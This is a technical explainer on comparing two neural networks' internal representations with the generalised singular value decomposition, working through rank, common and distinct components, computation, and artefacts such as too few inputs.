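# Comparing the internal representations of two neural networks with the generalised singular value decomposition

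## What does it mean to compare the internal representations of two networks?

A neural network's internal representation of a set of inputs is the table of intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its answers. The generalised singular value decomposition (GSVD), a method from linear algebra, factors two such tables together and separates the components that both contain from those that only one contains. It could therefore be used to find what two trained networks have learned in common. Defining "in common" is harder than the algebra, and whether the method works depends a good deal on the definition.

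### From a network to a table

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative results to zero), and outputs a new list. Each position in that list is called a unit, or neuron, and its value for a particular input is its activation.

Take a layer with three units and show the network four photographs: one of a cat, one of a car, one of a cat sitting on a car, and one of an empty street. Writing down every activation gives the layer's activation matrix, here with made-up numbers:

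| | cat | car | cat and car | empty street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each row of the table is a unit and each column is an input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the opposite convention, so "row" and "column" have to be swapped when moving between the two. Real tables are much bigger than this one. The image classifiers trained for *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) have layers of up to 4,096 units, so the table for one layer can have 4,096 rows, with a column for every image.

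Unit 1 responds to cats and unit 2 to cars. Unit 3 adds nothing new, because its row is the sum of the other two. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left once all such redundancy is removed, so this matrix has three rows but rank 2.

The row space is the set of all patterns over the columns that can be made by weighting and adding the rows. Here every such pattern has the form (a, b, a + b, 0). For example, three times unit 1 plus unit 2 gives (3, 1, 4, 0). The pattern (0, 0, 1, 0), which would pick out only the photograph with both a cat and a car, is not in the row space because its third entry is not the sum of its first two. The row space is a subspace, which means that weighting and adding patterns in it always produces another pattern in it. This subspace is a plane, with two dimensions because the rank is two, inside the four-dimensional space of all patterns over four photographs.

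### Taking one table apart

The ordinary singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a single matrix into a sum of simple matrices of decreasing strength. It relies on orthogonal matrices, which are square matrices that rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. For example, the orthogonal matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) sends (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Reordering the units is also an orthogonal transformation.

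The SVD writes a matrix as A = U Σ V^T, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. Each column of V is a pattern over the inputs. The matching column of U is a recipe for how strongly each unit takes part in that pattern, and the matching entry of Σ, the singular value, is the pattern's overall strength. The table above has two non-zero singular values, 3 and 1:

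- strength 3: recipe (1, 1, 2)/√6 over the units, pattern (1, 1, 2, 0)/√6 over the photographs
- strength 1: recipe (1, −1, 0)/√2 over the units, pattern (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 over the photographs

If we multiply each recipe by its pattern and strength, then add the two results, we get the table back exactly. The squared strengths, 9 and 1, add up to 10, which is the sum of the squared entries in the table, so the first component accounts for 90% of that sum.

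The SVD's two patterns are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", although the table has one unit for cats and another for cars. The SVD can't return both the cat pattern and the car pattern, because its patterns must be perpendicular and those two overlap on the third photograph. The patterns from a matrix factorisation therefore need not match what the individual units respond to.

### Which two networks?

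The cleanest comparison is between two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and often the order of the training data. The architecture, data and objective are the same, so any difference between their internal representations is due to chance. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then paired each first-layer unit in one network with its most correlated unit in another. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some units had a near-perfect counterpart and others had no close match. Shuffling the units in a layer, and moving their outgoing weights with them, doesn't change what the network computes, so pairing units by position would have made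 no sense.

When two networks have different architectures, even the sizes of their representations may differ, and only the inputs are common to both. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT-S, which process images quite differently but perform about equally well. The most ambitious claim based on such comparisons is that networks converge on one way of representing the world. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a weak version of this idea, in which similar algorithms recur, from a strong one, in which the representations themselves converge, and find less support for the strong one. Some of the apparent support came from the way similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed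 that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence disappeared in scores that compare the whole geometry, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

Researchers also compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, meaning the same model after further training on some narrower material. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses the term "model diffing" for the study of how representations and internal circuitry change during fine-tuning. Unit 12 of the tuned model began as unit 12 of the original, so matching units by position is reasonable, though less so the more training has changed them. The changes usually seem to be small. According to the work that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reviews, fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuits, with the changes concentrated in the higher layers. The two models' representations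 should therefore have a large common part and a small remainder, and researchers usually want to study the remainder.

### Why one number is not enough

Comparing internal representations can reveal differences between two networks that perform equally well. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports on pairs of networks with different training histories that then went through the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy, but they still disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions and their representations stayed measurably different.

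The consequences can be larger than 3%. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seeds. The final training losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that join cities, and tested it on combinations of cities from two regions that never appeared together in a fine-tuning example. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

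They also intervened by training two poor models to imitate a good one's output probabilities, but accuracy stayed at the floor. When they instead trained the poor models' layer-five activations to be closer to the good one's, and continued this during fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. This is fairly direct evidence that the difference between the models lay in their representations, although most of the work was done in a synthetic world and only partly repeated in two real language models.

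The usual tool for comparing representations is a representational similarity measure, which Klabunde and colleagues define as a function that takes two activation matrices and returns one number. Suppose such a measure averages the agreement over a hundred patterns and returns 0.65. The networks might share 65 patterns exactly and have nothing in common on the other 35, or they might agree moderately on all hundred. We can't tell from the score which patterns agree, but most practical questions depend on this, such as whether a fine-tuned model has learned something new or whether two vision models both rely on the background.

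Kondapaneni and colleagues make the same complaint, and their example suggests what a better answer would look like. One of their networks has a concept for a blue jay's tail that the other represents poorly, while both have a concept for the sky behind the bird. Their method first extracts a set of concepts from each network separately, then tries to predict one network's concepts from the other's activations.

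A joint factorisation might produce such a list in one step. The GSVD is roughly an SVD for two matrices with matching columns. It finds a single set of patterns for both matrices and gives each pattern a strength in each matrix. Patterns with strength in both would be common to the two networks, and the rest would belong to only one of them. *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison* (2026) uses the method this way on pairs of datasets, ordering the directions from those that contribute most to the first dataset to those that contribute most to the second. No published study seems to have applied it to the activations of two trained networks, so the case for doing so has to rest on the algebra and on what the GSVD or related methods have done elsewhere.

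### Three things "the same" can mean

Even if the factorisation returns many common components, whether the networks know the same things and whether they have the same features are separate questions.

The loosest claim is that two representations carry the same information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define this to mean that once you know either representation, the other adds nothing about the input. In symbols, I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0, where X is the input, Z₁ and Z₂ are the representations, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The form of the representations doesn't matter. For example, the numerals 37 and XXXVII carry the same information (*How can deep learning advance computational modeling of sensory information processing?*,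 2018).

A network with a single unit whose activations on the four photographs were (3, 2, 1, 0) would identify each photograph just as well as the three-unit table does. But no scaling or shifting of (3, 2, 1, 0) gives the cat pattern (1, 0, 1, 0), so a reader limited to linear operations can't recover "cat" from it. Almudévar and Ortega account for this in their theory by measuring only the information that a given class of readers can use, so two representations can differ for a simple reader but match for a more capable one.

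Spanning the same subspace is a stricter requirement, since the two row spaces must be identical. A second network could have rows (1, 1, 2, 0), (1, −1, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 4, 0) on the same photographs. Its first unit behaves like unit 3 of the first table and its other two match no unit there, yet the row space is the same. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) explains that the subspace matters because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the units, so it could form the same sums from either set. This holds only for the inputs in the table, and four photographs is a small sample.

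Wang and colleagues looked for such matches between networks trained from different starting weights and found very few in almost all convolutional layers. Li and colleagues had earlier concluded that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but differ in the units that span them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues counted whole units, and a unit qualified only if its entire row lay in or very near the span of the other network's matched units. Two networks can share many directions while every unit mixes a shared direction with an unshared one, in which case the count is zero. A method that works with directions instead of units could still find the overlap, which is a reason to try the GSVD.

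The third claim is that the networks have the same features. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network represents and can use, and researchers often model it as a direction in the space of activations. They have not agreed on a definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions without firmly committing to any, but they insisted that "cat" and "car" are features in a way that "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are not. That standard is hard to apply to the two networks above. The second has a unit for the sum and a unit for the difference, and adding the two and halving the result gives exactly the cat pattern. We can't tell from the activation matrix whether this network has a cat feature, because the answer depends on what the later layers do with that direction. Barez and colleagues accordingly require a feature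 to be causally relevant, meaning that changing its activation should change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

The choice of features to look for also matters. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear readouts of its activations identified pieces as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified them as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy. Some features aren't single directions. For example, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

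Two networks can also share features without sharing a subspace. Elhage and colleagues showed in small networks that a layer can store more features than it has units, with some interference between the features. They call this superposition. Two networks that each store the same three features in two units can do so in different ways and have different row spaces. The GSVD uses only the activation matrices, so its common components bear most directly on the claim that the networks share a subspace.

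## How does the GSVD split two matrices into common and distinct parts?

The GSVD gives each pattern a strength in each matrix. A pattern with non-zero strength in both matrices is a common component, while a pattern with zero strength in one matrix is a distinct component that belongs only to the other.

### The decomposition

Let A and B hold the activations of two networks on the same n inputs, so that each matrix has n columns. A has m₁ rows and B has m₂ rows, one for each unit. Put A on top of B to get a taller matrix with m₁ + m₂ rows. Call it the stack, and let q be its rank. The GSVD is

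A = U C X^T and B = V S X^T

with these parts:

- X has n rows and q columns. Each column is a pattern over the inputs, and both matrices use the same patterns. X has full column rank, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others.
- U and V are orthogonal. Their columns are recipes over the units of the first and the second network.
- C and S hold the strengths. Each has q columns with at most one non-zero entry per column, c_i in column i of C and s_i in column i of S. Strengths are never negative, and c_i² + s_i² = 1 for every i.

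Multiplying this out gives A as the sum of c_i u_i x_i^T and B as the sum of s_i v_i x_i^T, where x_i is the i-th pattern and u_i and v_i are its recipes in the two networks. The ratio c_i/s_i, called the generalised singular value, is infinite for a component that only A has and zero for one that only B has.

In an ordinary SVD the patterns are perpendicular and have length 1. The columns of X generally have neither property. They usually can't be perpendicular because the GSVD uses the same patterns for both matrices while keeping the recipes perpendicular within each network. Their lengths vary because c_i and s_i only describe how a component divides between the matrices, so the length of x_i has to reflect the component's overall size. Component i contributes c_i² times the squared length of x_i to the sum of squared entries of A, and s_i² times the same squared length to the sum for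 B. A component can therefore have c_i² = 0.5 and still be too small to matter in either network.

Van Loan introduced the decomposition in 1976, and Paige and Saunders generalised it in 1981. According to Zhang's *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015), Van Loan's version required one of the matrices to have at least as many rows as columns, while Paige and Saunders required only that both have the same number of columns. This matters for activation matrices because a layer with 4,096 units and 50,000 images has far more columns than rows. Some textbook versions still include a size condition, such as the theorem in *Numerical Matrix Decomposition* (2021), which assumes that A has at least as many rows as columns.

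The GSVD requires A and B to have the same number of columns, but not the same column space. A's column space contains every weighted sum of A's columns, and each sum is a list of activations for the first network's units. B's column space contains the same kind of lists for the second network's units. If one network has 512 units and the other has 768, the lists in the two column spaces have different lengths. Edelman and Wang (2019), in *The GSVD*, compare looking for an angle between the two column spaces to looking for an angle other than 90 degrees between the x-axis and the y-axis.

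### A small example

Take two networks with two units each and show both the same four inputs:

| | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 | input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unit 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks have a unit that responds only to input 1, though A's responds twice as strongly. Only A responds to input 2, only B responds to input 3, and neither responds to input 4. The stack has rank 3, so there are three components:

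| pattern x | c² | s² | c/s | belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | infinite | A only |
| √5 × (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | both |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | B only |

The common component has squared length 5, of which 4 comes from A's entry of 2 and 1 from B's entry of 1, giving the proportions 0.8 and 0.2. As a check, the first row of B is √0.2 × √5 × (1, 0, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 0). The common component makes up half of B's total sum of squares (1 out of 2), even though its s² is only 0.2. This is because the strength s² compares B with A on one component and doesn't measure how important that component is within B.

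The 0.8 reflects only the scale of A, not 80% agreement between the networks or better learning of the pattern by A than by B. If we halve every entry of A, the common component's c² becomes 0.5, and if we multiply every entry by ten instead, it becomes 400/401, or about 0.998. The pattern is the same in all three cases, and the two distinct components keep their strengths of 1 and 0. In general, multiplying A by a positive number t multiplies every generalised singular value by t. Edelman and Wang use the corresponding rule for rescaling the second matrix. Whether a common component is "balanced", with c² near 0.5, therefore depends on how we scale the two matrices beforehand.

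The columns also have to correspond. Aiello, Ponnapalli and Alter (2018) used the GSVD to compare tumour and normal DNA in *Mathematically universal and biologically consistent astrocytoma genotype encodes for transformation*. They name a one-to-one match between the columns as the GSVD's only assumption and do not require the rows to match. If we swap the first and fourth columns of A but leave B alone, the computation still runs without error because both matrices still have four columns. But the stack now has rank 4, and the common component is gone. Making the same swap in both matrices would only reorder the entries of each pattern.

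### How many components of each kind?

The three ranks determine how many components of each kind there are. Multiplying by V and by X^T doesn't change the rank of S, because V is invertible and X has full column rank. So rank(B) equals rank(S), which is the number of components with s_i above zero. The remaining q − rank(B) components have s_i = 0 and therefore c_i = 1. They belong to A alone. The same argument with A and B exchanged gives q − rank(A) components that belong to B alone. Subtracting both groups from q leaves

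q − (q − rank(B)) − (q − rank(A)) = rank(A) + rank(B) − q

common components. For the small example this is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Edelman and Wang tabulate the same three counts. De Moor (1994), in *On the Structure of Generalized Singular Value and QR Decompositions*, showed that ranks fix the structure of a whole family of such decompositions for any number of matrices.

The number of common components equals the dimension of the intersection of the two row spaces, which is the set of patterns that we can build both from A's units and from B's. The patterns with c_i above zero span the row space of A, and those with s_i above zero span the row space of B. Because the columns of X are independent, the patterns in both lists span exactly the intersection. This intersection is central to the theory of the GSVD in *On a Variational Formulation of the Generalized Singular Value Decomposition* by Chu,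 Funderlic and Golub. Two networks span the same subspace on the given inputs, which is the second meaning of "in common" from the previous section, exactly when every component is common.

The formula is less informative when the matrices have few columns and many rows. In Aiello and colleagues' study, each matrix had 85 columns, one per patient, and about 2.8 million rows, one per stretch of DNA. They assume that both matrices have full column rank, so rank(A), rank(B) and q are all 85, which makes all 85 components common and none strictly distinct. They call a pattern "approximately exclusive" to one dataset when the ratio of its strengths in the two datasets is very large or very small. These nearly distinct components can be identified from their strengths, but not from the count.

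The count can also understate how much two matrices share, because it includes only exact overlap. Suppose A has the single row (1, 0) and B the single row (1, 0.01). The rows are almost identical, but the stack has rank 2, so the number of common components is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The GSVD returns one component for A alone and one for B alone, with nearly parallel patterns. If we replace the 0.01 with zero, the stack's rank drops to 1 and the GSVD returns a single common component with c² = 0.5.

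Edelman and Wang identify this drop in the rank of the stack as the decomposition's only true discontinuity. The change from a very large ratio to an infinite one is gradual by comparison. In their example of this gradual change, A has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), and B has the single row (1, 1). The generalised singular values are 2.4 and infinity. Adding a second row (0, ε) to B, with ε small, leaves the first value very near 2.4 and makes the second about 5/ε. For ε = 0.01, the second value is about 500 and its s² is about 0.000004. The number of common components rises from one to two, but neither component's strengths change much.

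The strengths are a better guide than the counts when a component is weak in one matrix, but they don't help when two patterns are nearly parallel, because the GSVD assigns one to each matrix at full strength. One response is joint truncation, which reduces the stacked matrix to its leading directions before the split. In the example with (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), keeping only the leading direction makes the two rows nearly identical, so the GSVD gives one common component with c² close to 0.5.

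### Computing it

Software doesn't have to search for the shared patterns. Zhang's proof that the GSVD always exists is also a recipe for computing it, in two stages. The first finds perpendicular directions for the stack, and the second, the cosine-sine (CS) decomposition, divides them between the two matrices. The steps are:

1. Write the stack as P R, where P has q perpendicular columns of length 1. An ordinary SVD of the stack does this, and so does a QR factorisation, another standard way of making columns perpendicular. In the small example, the stack's columns are (2, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and a column of zeros. The first three are already perpendicular, so we only need to divide the first by its length, √5, and drop the last.
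2. Cut P horizontally into P_A, which has the rows that came from A, and P_B, which has the rest. Since the columns of P are perpendicular and have length 1, P_A^T P_A + P_B^T P_B = I, the identity matrix.
3. Take the SVD of the upper part, P_A = U C W^T. Its singular values are the strengths c_i. In the example P_A has rows (2/√5, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the strengths are 1, 0.894 and 0. Squaring 0.894 gives the 0.8 found earlier.
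4. Multiply the lower part by the same W. The identity in step 2 guarantees that the columns of P_B W are perpendicular, with lengths √(1 − c_i²). Those lengths are the strengths s_i, and rescaling the non-zero columns to length 1 gives the recipes in V. If V needs more columns, any perpendicular ones will do.
5. Set X^T = W^T R. Then A = P_A R = U C W^T R = U C X^T, and the same substitution works for B.

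The important step is step 4, where one rotation makes the columns of both P_A and P_B perpendicular. Two unrelated matrices would normally need two different rotations. One is enough here because P_A and P_B are the upper and lower parts of the same set of perpendicular columns, so whatever length a direction lacks in the upper part must be in the lower part.

MATLAB's built-in function follows this route, and its documentation page, MathWorks' *gsvd*, has an example we can check against the rank formula. The first matrix is 3 by 5 with rank 2, and the second is 5 by 5 with rank 5. The stack has rank 5, so there should be two common components and three that belong only to the second matrix. The function returns three zeros and the ratios 0.0439 and 1.1109, as expected. If we exchange the matrices, the three zeros should become infinite values, but the function returns two infinite values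 and one of about 3.9 × 10¹⁶, because rounding left a tiny number in the denominator instead of a zero. Anyone counting distinct components on a computer therefore has to choose a threshold below which a strength counts as zero.

A full GSVD may be out of reach for large, sparse problems, and people then usually compute only some of the components, as Li (2024) explains in *Characterizing GSVD by singular value expansion of linear operators and its computation*. Several of the methods reviewed there find the components with the largest or smallest ratios, which are the most one-sided. Other methods look for components near a chosen value. Someone looking for what two networks share may need the second kind of method, because balanced components, with a ratio near 1, usually lie in the middle of the range.

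Statisticians also use "GSVD" for a different technique, a weighted SVD of a single matrix. *Generalized eigen, singular value, and partial least squares decompositions* (Beaton, 2020) defines it for a data matrix with two companion matrices, one holding weights or constraints for the rows and the other for the columns. The factors are perpendicular with respect to those weights, and with no weighting the result is the ordinary SVD. Beaton's R package is called GSVD and its function `gsvd()`, so a researcher who installs it to compare two networks will get the wrong decomposition. Beaton notes that Van Loan's version is also called the "quotient SVD", which is a safer term to search for.

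### The link to eigenvalues

Another way to find the components is through an eigenvalue problem. An ordinary eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches. In the generalised version there are two matrices, and we look for a vector w that both send to the same vector apart from a scale factor:

A^T A w = λ B^T B w

The vector w contains one weight for each input. The product Aw is the weighted sum of the first network's activations over those inputs, and its squared length is w^T A^T A w.

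Substituting the GSVD into A^T A and B^T B shows the link. In the present notation, *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) gives A^T A = X C^T C X^T and B^T B = X S^T S X^T. If X^T w_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, then A^T A w_i = c_i² x_i and B^T B w_i = s_i² x_i. Both are multiples of the pattern x_i, so w_i solves the problem with λ = c_i²/s_i², the square of the generalised singular value. For the common component of the small example, w is proportional to (1, 0, 0, 0) and λ = 4.

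Common components have a finite λ above zero. Components that belong to B alone have λ = 0, and Chu and colleagues assign λ = ∞ to those that belong to A alone. If neither network responds to a weighting, both sides of the equation are zero and any λ solves it, so λ is uninformative. This happens in the small example when only input 4 has weight.

Chu and colleagues also relate the common components to the ratio ‖Aw‖/‖Bw‖, which measures how much more strongly the first network responds to a weighting w than the second does. The generalised singular values are the finite, non-zero stationary values of this ratio, meaning its values at points where a very small change in w has no first-order effect. In the small example, w = (1, 0, 0, 0) gives a ratio of 2. Adding weight on input 2 raises the ratio, because only A responds to it, and adding weight on input 3 lowers it. The common component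 is therefore at neither the maximum nor the minimum of the ratio, so a search for the weighting that best separates the two networks would miss it.

The weightings w_i and the patterns x_i generally point in different directions, though they line up in the small example because its patterns are perpendicular. In Edelman and Wang's matrices, A has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4), and B is the single row (1, 1). Solving the equation gives a common component with pattern (2.6, 2.6), c = 12/13 and s = 5/13, and a component for A alone with pattern (1.8, −3.2). These patterns aren't perpendicular, and the weighting for A's own component points in a different direction from its pattern. That weighting is proportional to (1, −1), which B maps to zero.

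Zhang, Li and Chu and colleagues all use X for a matrix whose inverse appears in the decomposition, so the columns of their X are weightings, whereas the columns of MATLAB's X are patterns. The patterns show which inputs have a large value in a common component.

If B is square and invertible, the generalised singular values are the ordinary singular values of AB⁻¹, hence the name "quotient SVD". For other matrices, replacing the inverse with the pseudoinverse, which exists for every matrix, can give the wrong values. With the matrices above, it gives 2.5 instead of 2.4. Edelman and Wang trace the error to A's distinct component and prove that removing that component's recipe from A first gives the right value.

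Solving the eigenproblem directly is also less accurate, because it requires forming A^T A and B^T B, which squares the strengths. A direction 10⁻⁹ times as strong as the leading one becomes 10⁻¹⁸ times as strong, and double-precision arithmetic, with about 16 significant digits, may lose it completely. The GSVD avoids forming these products, as *A Generalized CUR decomposition for matrix pairs* (2021) points out.

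### An angle for each component

Edelman and Wang call their geometric interpretation of the decomposition "matrix trigonometry". In the simplest case, there is one input and each network has one unit, with an activation of 4 in the first and 3 in the second. These are the horizontal and vertical sides of a right triangle with hypotenuse 5. The cosine of the hypotenuse's angle from the horizontal is c = 4/5, and the sine is s = 3/5. The generalised singular value is the cotangent, 4/3. A shallow angle means the first network responds more strongly than the second.

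With more units and inputs, each column of the stack lists both networks' activations on one input. The weighted sums of these columns form a flat q-dimensional space inside the larger space of all lists of m₁ + m₂ numbers. In the larger space, the directions that involve only the first network's units correspond to the horizontal axis, and those that involve only the second network's units correspond to the vertical axis.

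Projecting a sphere of radius 1 in the flat space onto the horizontal directions gives an ellipse, or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Its axes point along the recipes u_i, and their half-lengths are the strengths c_i. Projecting the same sphere onto the vertical directions gives axes along v_i with half-lengths s_i. Each component therefore has its own triangle and its own angle. In the small example, the angle is 0° for A's distinct component, about 27° for the common component, and 90° for B's distinct component.

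Each angle measures a pattern's relative strength in the two matrices, not misalignment between two patterns. In the small example, the common pattern is exactly the same in both matrices, but its angle is 27° because the pattern is twice as strong in A. Aiello and colleagues shift the angle so that zero means equal strength, and warn that it is different from the angles of canonical correlation analysis, another method for comparing two tables.

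### Components that the decomposition leaves open

Aiello and colleagues state that if all the ratios are different, each component is unique except that the signs of its pattern and both recipes can be flipped together. They add that if several components have the same ratio, the GSVD fixes only the subspace those components span.

The reason is short. Suppose k components all have strengths c and s. Collect their patterns as the columns of X_k and their recipes as the columns of U_k and V_k. Together they contribute c U_k X_k^T to A and s V_k X_k^T to B. Now take any k-by-k orthogonal matrix G. Since G G^T = I,

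c U_k X_k^T = c (U_k G)(X_k G)^T and s V_k X_k^T = s (V_k G)(X_k G)^T.

The rotated recipes are still perpendicular and the strengths haven't changed, so the rotated components are another valid GSVD of the same two matrices. This argument works only if the strengths are equal. If they differed, we couldn't factor them out of the product as a single number, and the rotation would mix recipes of different strengths.

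Individual directions are therefore hardest to interpret when the two networks agree perfectly. If A and B are identical, every component has c² = 0.5, and any rotation of the components gives another valid GSVD. Suppose both networks have one unit for cats and one for cars, with activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) on the four photographs from the previous section. One valid GSVD has the cat pattern and the car pattern as its two common components, each multiplied by √2. Another has (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), which are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". Both reproduce the two matrices exactly, and the GSVD gives no basis for choosing between them, so it can show that the networks share a plane but can't identify "cat" as one of the things they share.

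An ordinary SVD of either matrix would distinguish between these bases, because "cat plus car" has a larger singular value than "cat minus car". The GSVD sorts components only by how they divide between the two matrices, and here they all divide equally. We could add a tie-breaking rule, such as requiring the tied patterns to be perpendicular, which here selects the sum and the difference. But those directions would then come from the rule, and the agreement between the networks would not be evidence for them.

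Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. Let A have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). If B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1.001), the patterns lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1). If B instead has rows (1, 0.001) and (0, 1), they lie very close to (1, 1) and (1, −1). Changing two entries of B by 0.001 turns both patterns by about 45°, but every c² stays within 0.001 of 0.5 and the shared plane stays the same.

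Distinct components have the same freedom. All the components that belong to A alone have an infinite ratio, so they are tied. If A has twenty of them, the GSVD identifies a twenty-dimensional subspace but does not order the directions within it. Nearly distinct components can have different finite ratios, which fix their directions, but these ratios may depend on very small strengths in the other matrix.

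Individual directions are best determined where the ratios are well separated, meaning that the two networks differ by clearly different amounts on different patterns. For balanced components, it is safer to report the subspace they span. *A Higher-Order Generalized Singular Value Decomposition for Comparison of Global mRNA Expression* extends the method to three or more matrices and likewise defines what they have in common as a subspace, spanned by patterns whose generalised singular values are equal in every pair of matrices.

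## When is the common part an artefact of how the matrices were built?

The number of common components depends only on three ranks, which depend partly on choices unrelated to what the networks learned. The analyst must choose what the columns represent, how many inputs to use, how to scale each matrix and how much of it to discard as noise. Each choice can create or remove common components.

### Matching by inputs or by units

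So far every column has stood for an input, and we have matched the two matrices input by input. This is the shared-inputs arrangement. If we transpose both matrices, so that the columns stand for units and the rows for inputs, we get the shared-units arrangement.

When both networks receive the same inputs, the GSVD compares the Gram matrices A^T A and B^T B. Entry (j, k) of A^T A is the dot product of the first network's activation vectors for inputs j and k, so it is large when the network responds strongly and similarly to both. With n inputs, both matrices are n by n however many units the networks have, so we can compare a layer of 512 units with one of 768.

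Each Gram matrix compares inputs, but the two matrices together also let us compare the networks' units without deciding which unit corresponds to which. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives the same number as taking the dot product of every unit in one network with every unit in the other, squaring each and adding up the squares. In the small example from the previous section, A has rows (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), B has rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and both sums are 4.

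With shared units, the GSVD compares AA^T with BB^T instead. Entry (i, k) describes how units i and k vary together, and if we first subtract each unit's mean, it is their covariance up to a constant factor. The two layers must have the same width, but the inputs needn't correspond or even be equal in number. *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison* uses this arrangement with pixels in place of units. One matrix holds 900 images of one handwritten digit and the other holds 900 images of another digit. The matrices share 784 pixel positions, but the images aren't paired. The shared patterns are therefore images, such as a blend of a 4 and a 9.

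Matching pixels by position is safe because pixel 300 is the same place in every image. Matching units by position is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version, but not for two networks trained from different seeds. Suppose two networks with two units each compute the same thing, but only unit 1 is active in the first network and only unit 2 in the second. In the shared-units arrangement, all the activity of the first network lies along (1, 0) and all the activity of the second along (0, 1), so the GSVD returns one distinct component for each network and no common component. In the shared-inputs arrangement, the two row spaces are identical and there is one common component with c² = 0.5. For separately trained networks we therefore need shared inputs, unless we first match the units some other way.

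### Too few inputs

Take two layers of 512 units that have nothing to do with each other, for instance two tables of independent random numbers. Show them n inputs. Each matrix has rank 512 or n, whichever is smaller, and the stack has rank 1,024 or n, whichever is smaller. The formula from the previous section, rank(A) + rank(B) − q, then gives:

| inputs | rank of A and of B | rank of stack | common | A only | B only |
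|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 512 | 800 | 224 | 288 | 288 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 1,024 | 0 | 512 | 512 |
| 10,000 | 512 | 1,024 | 0 | 512 | 512 |

With 400 inputs, the two unrelated layers appear to have everything in common because a 400-dimensional space is too small for their row spaces to be separate. Two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space must share at least a line, because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Similarly, two 512-dimensional row spaces inside an 800-dimensional space must share at least 224 dimensions. In general, we need at least as many inputs as the two layers have units in total, so a layer of 512 and one of 768 need 1,280. If we subtract each unit's mean, we need one more input, since centring removes a dimension.

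The tumour study in the previous section, with 85 patients and millions of rows per table, had only common components for the same reason. Smilde, Måge and colleagues (2016), in *Common and Distinct Components in Data Fusion*, warn that without further processing, the common components of such tables will probably be noise. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that if a similarity score doesn't change when we apply an invertible linear transformation to a layer's units, it can't distinguish between any two layers whose rank equals the number of inputs. The number of common components is a score of this kind, because such a transformation doesn't change the row space. Kornblith and colleagues add that some convolutional networks have more units in a layer than there are images in the training set, so a fair comparison could need more data than the training did.

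The count doesn't expose these spurious components, and the strengths don't help much either. For independent Gaussian noise, standard results on random subspaces give the distribution of the strengths. With 400 inputs, c² runs from about 0.01 to 0.99, and about 64 of the 400 components have c² between 0.4 and 0.6. A researcher who kept only these balanced components would still report dozens of spurious ones.

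Adding inputs removes forced overlap only if the inputs are varied enough. Suppose each network's first layer takes 512 random weighted sums of the same 784 pixels, with no nonlinearity. Every unit's row is then a weighted sum of pixel rows, so the stacked matrix can't have rank above 784, and the two layers share at least 512 + 512 − 784 = 240 dimensions whether we use a thousand images or a million. Both layers do contain these common patterns, but neither has learned anything. A nonlinearity would take the activations out of the pixels' row space and lower the exact count, though much of the approximate overlap could remain.

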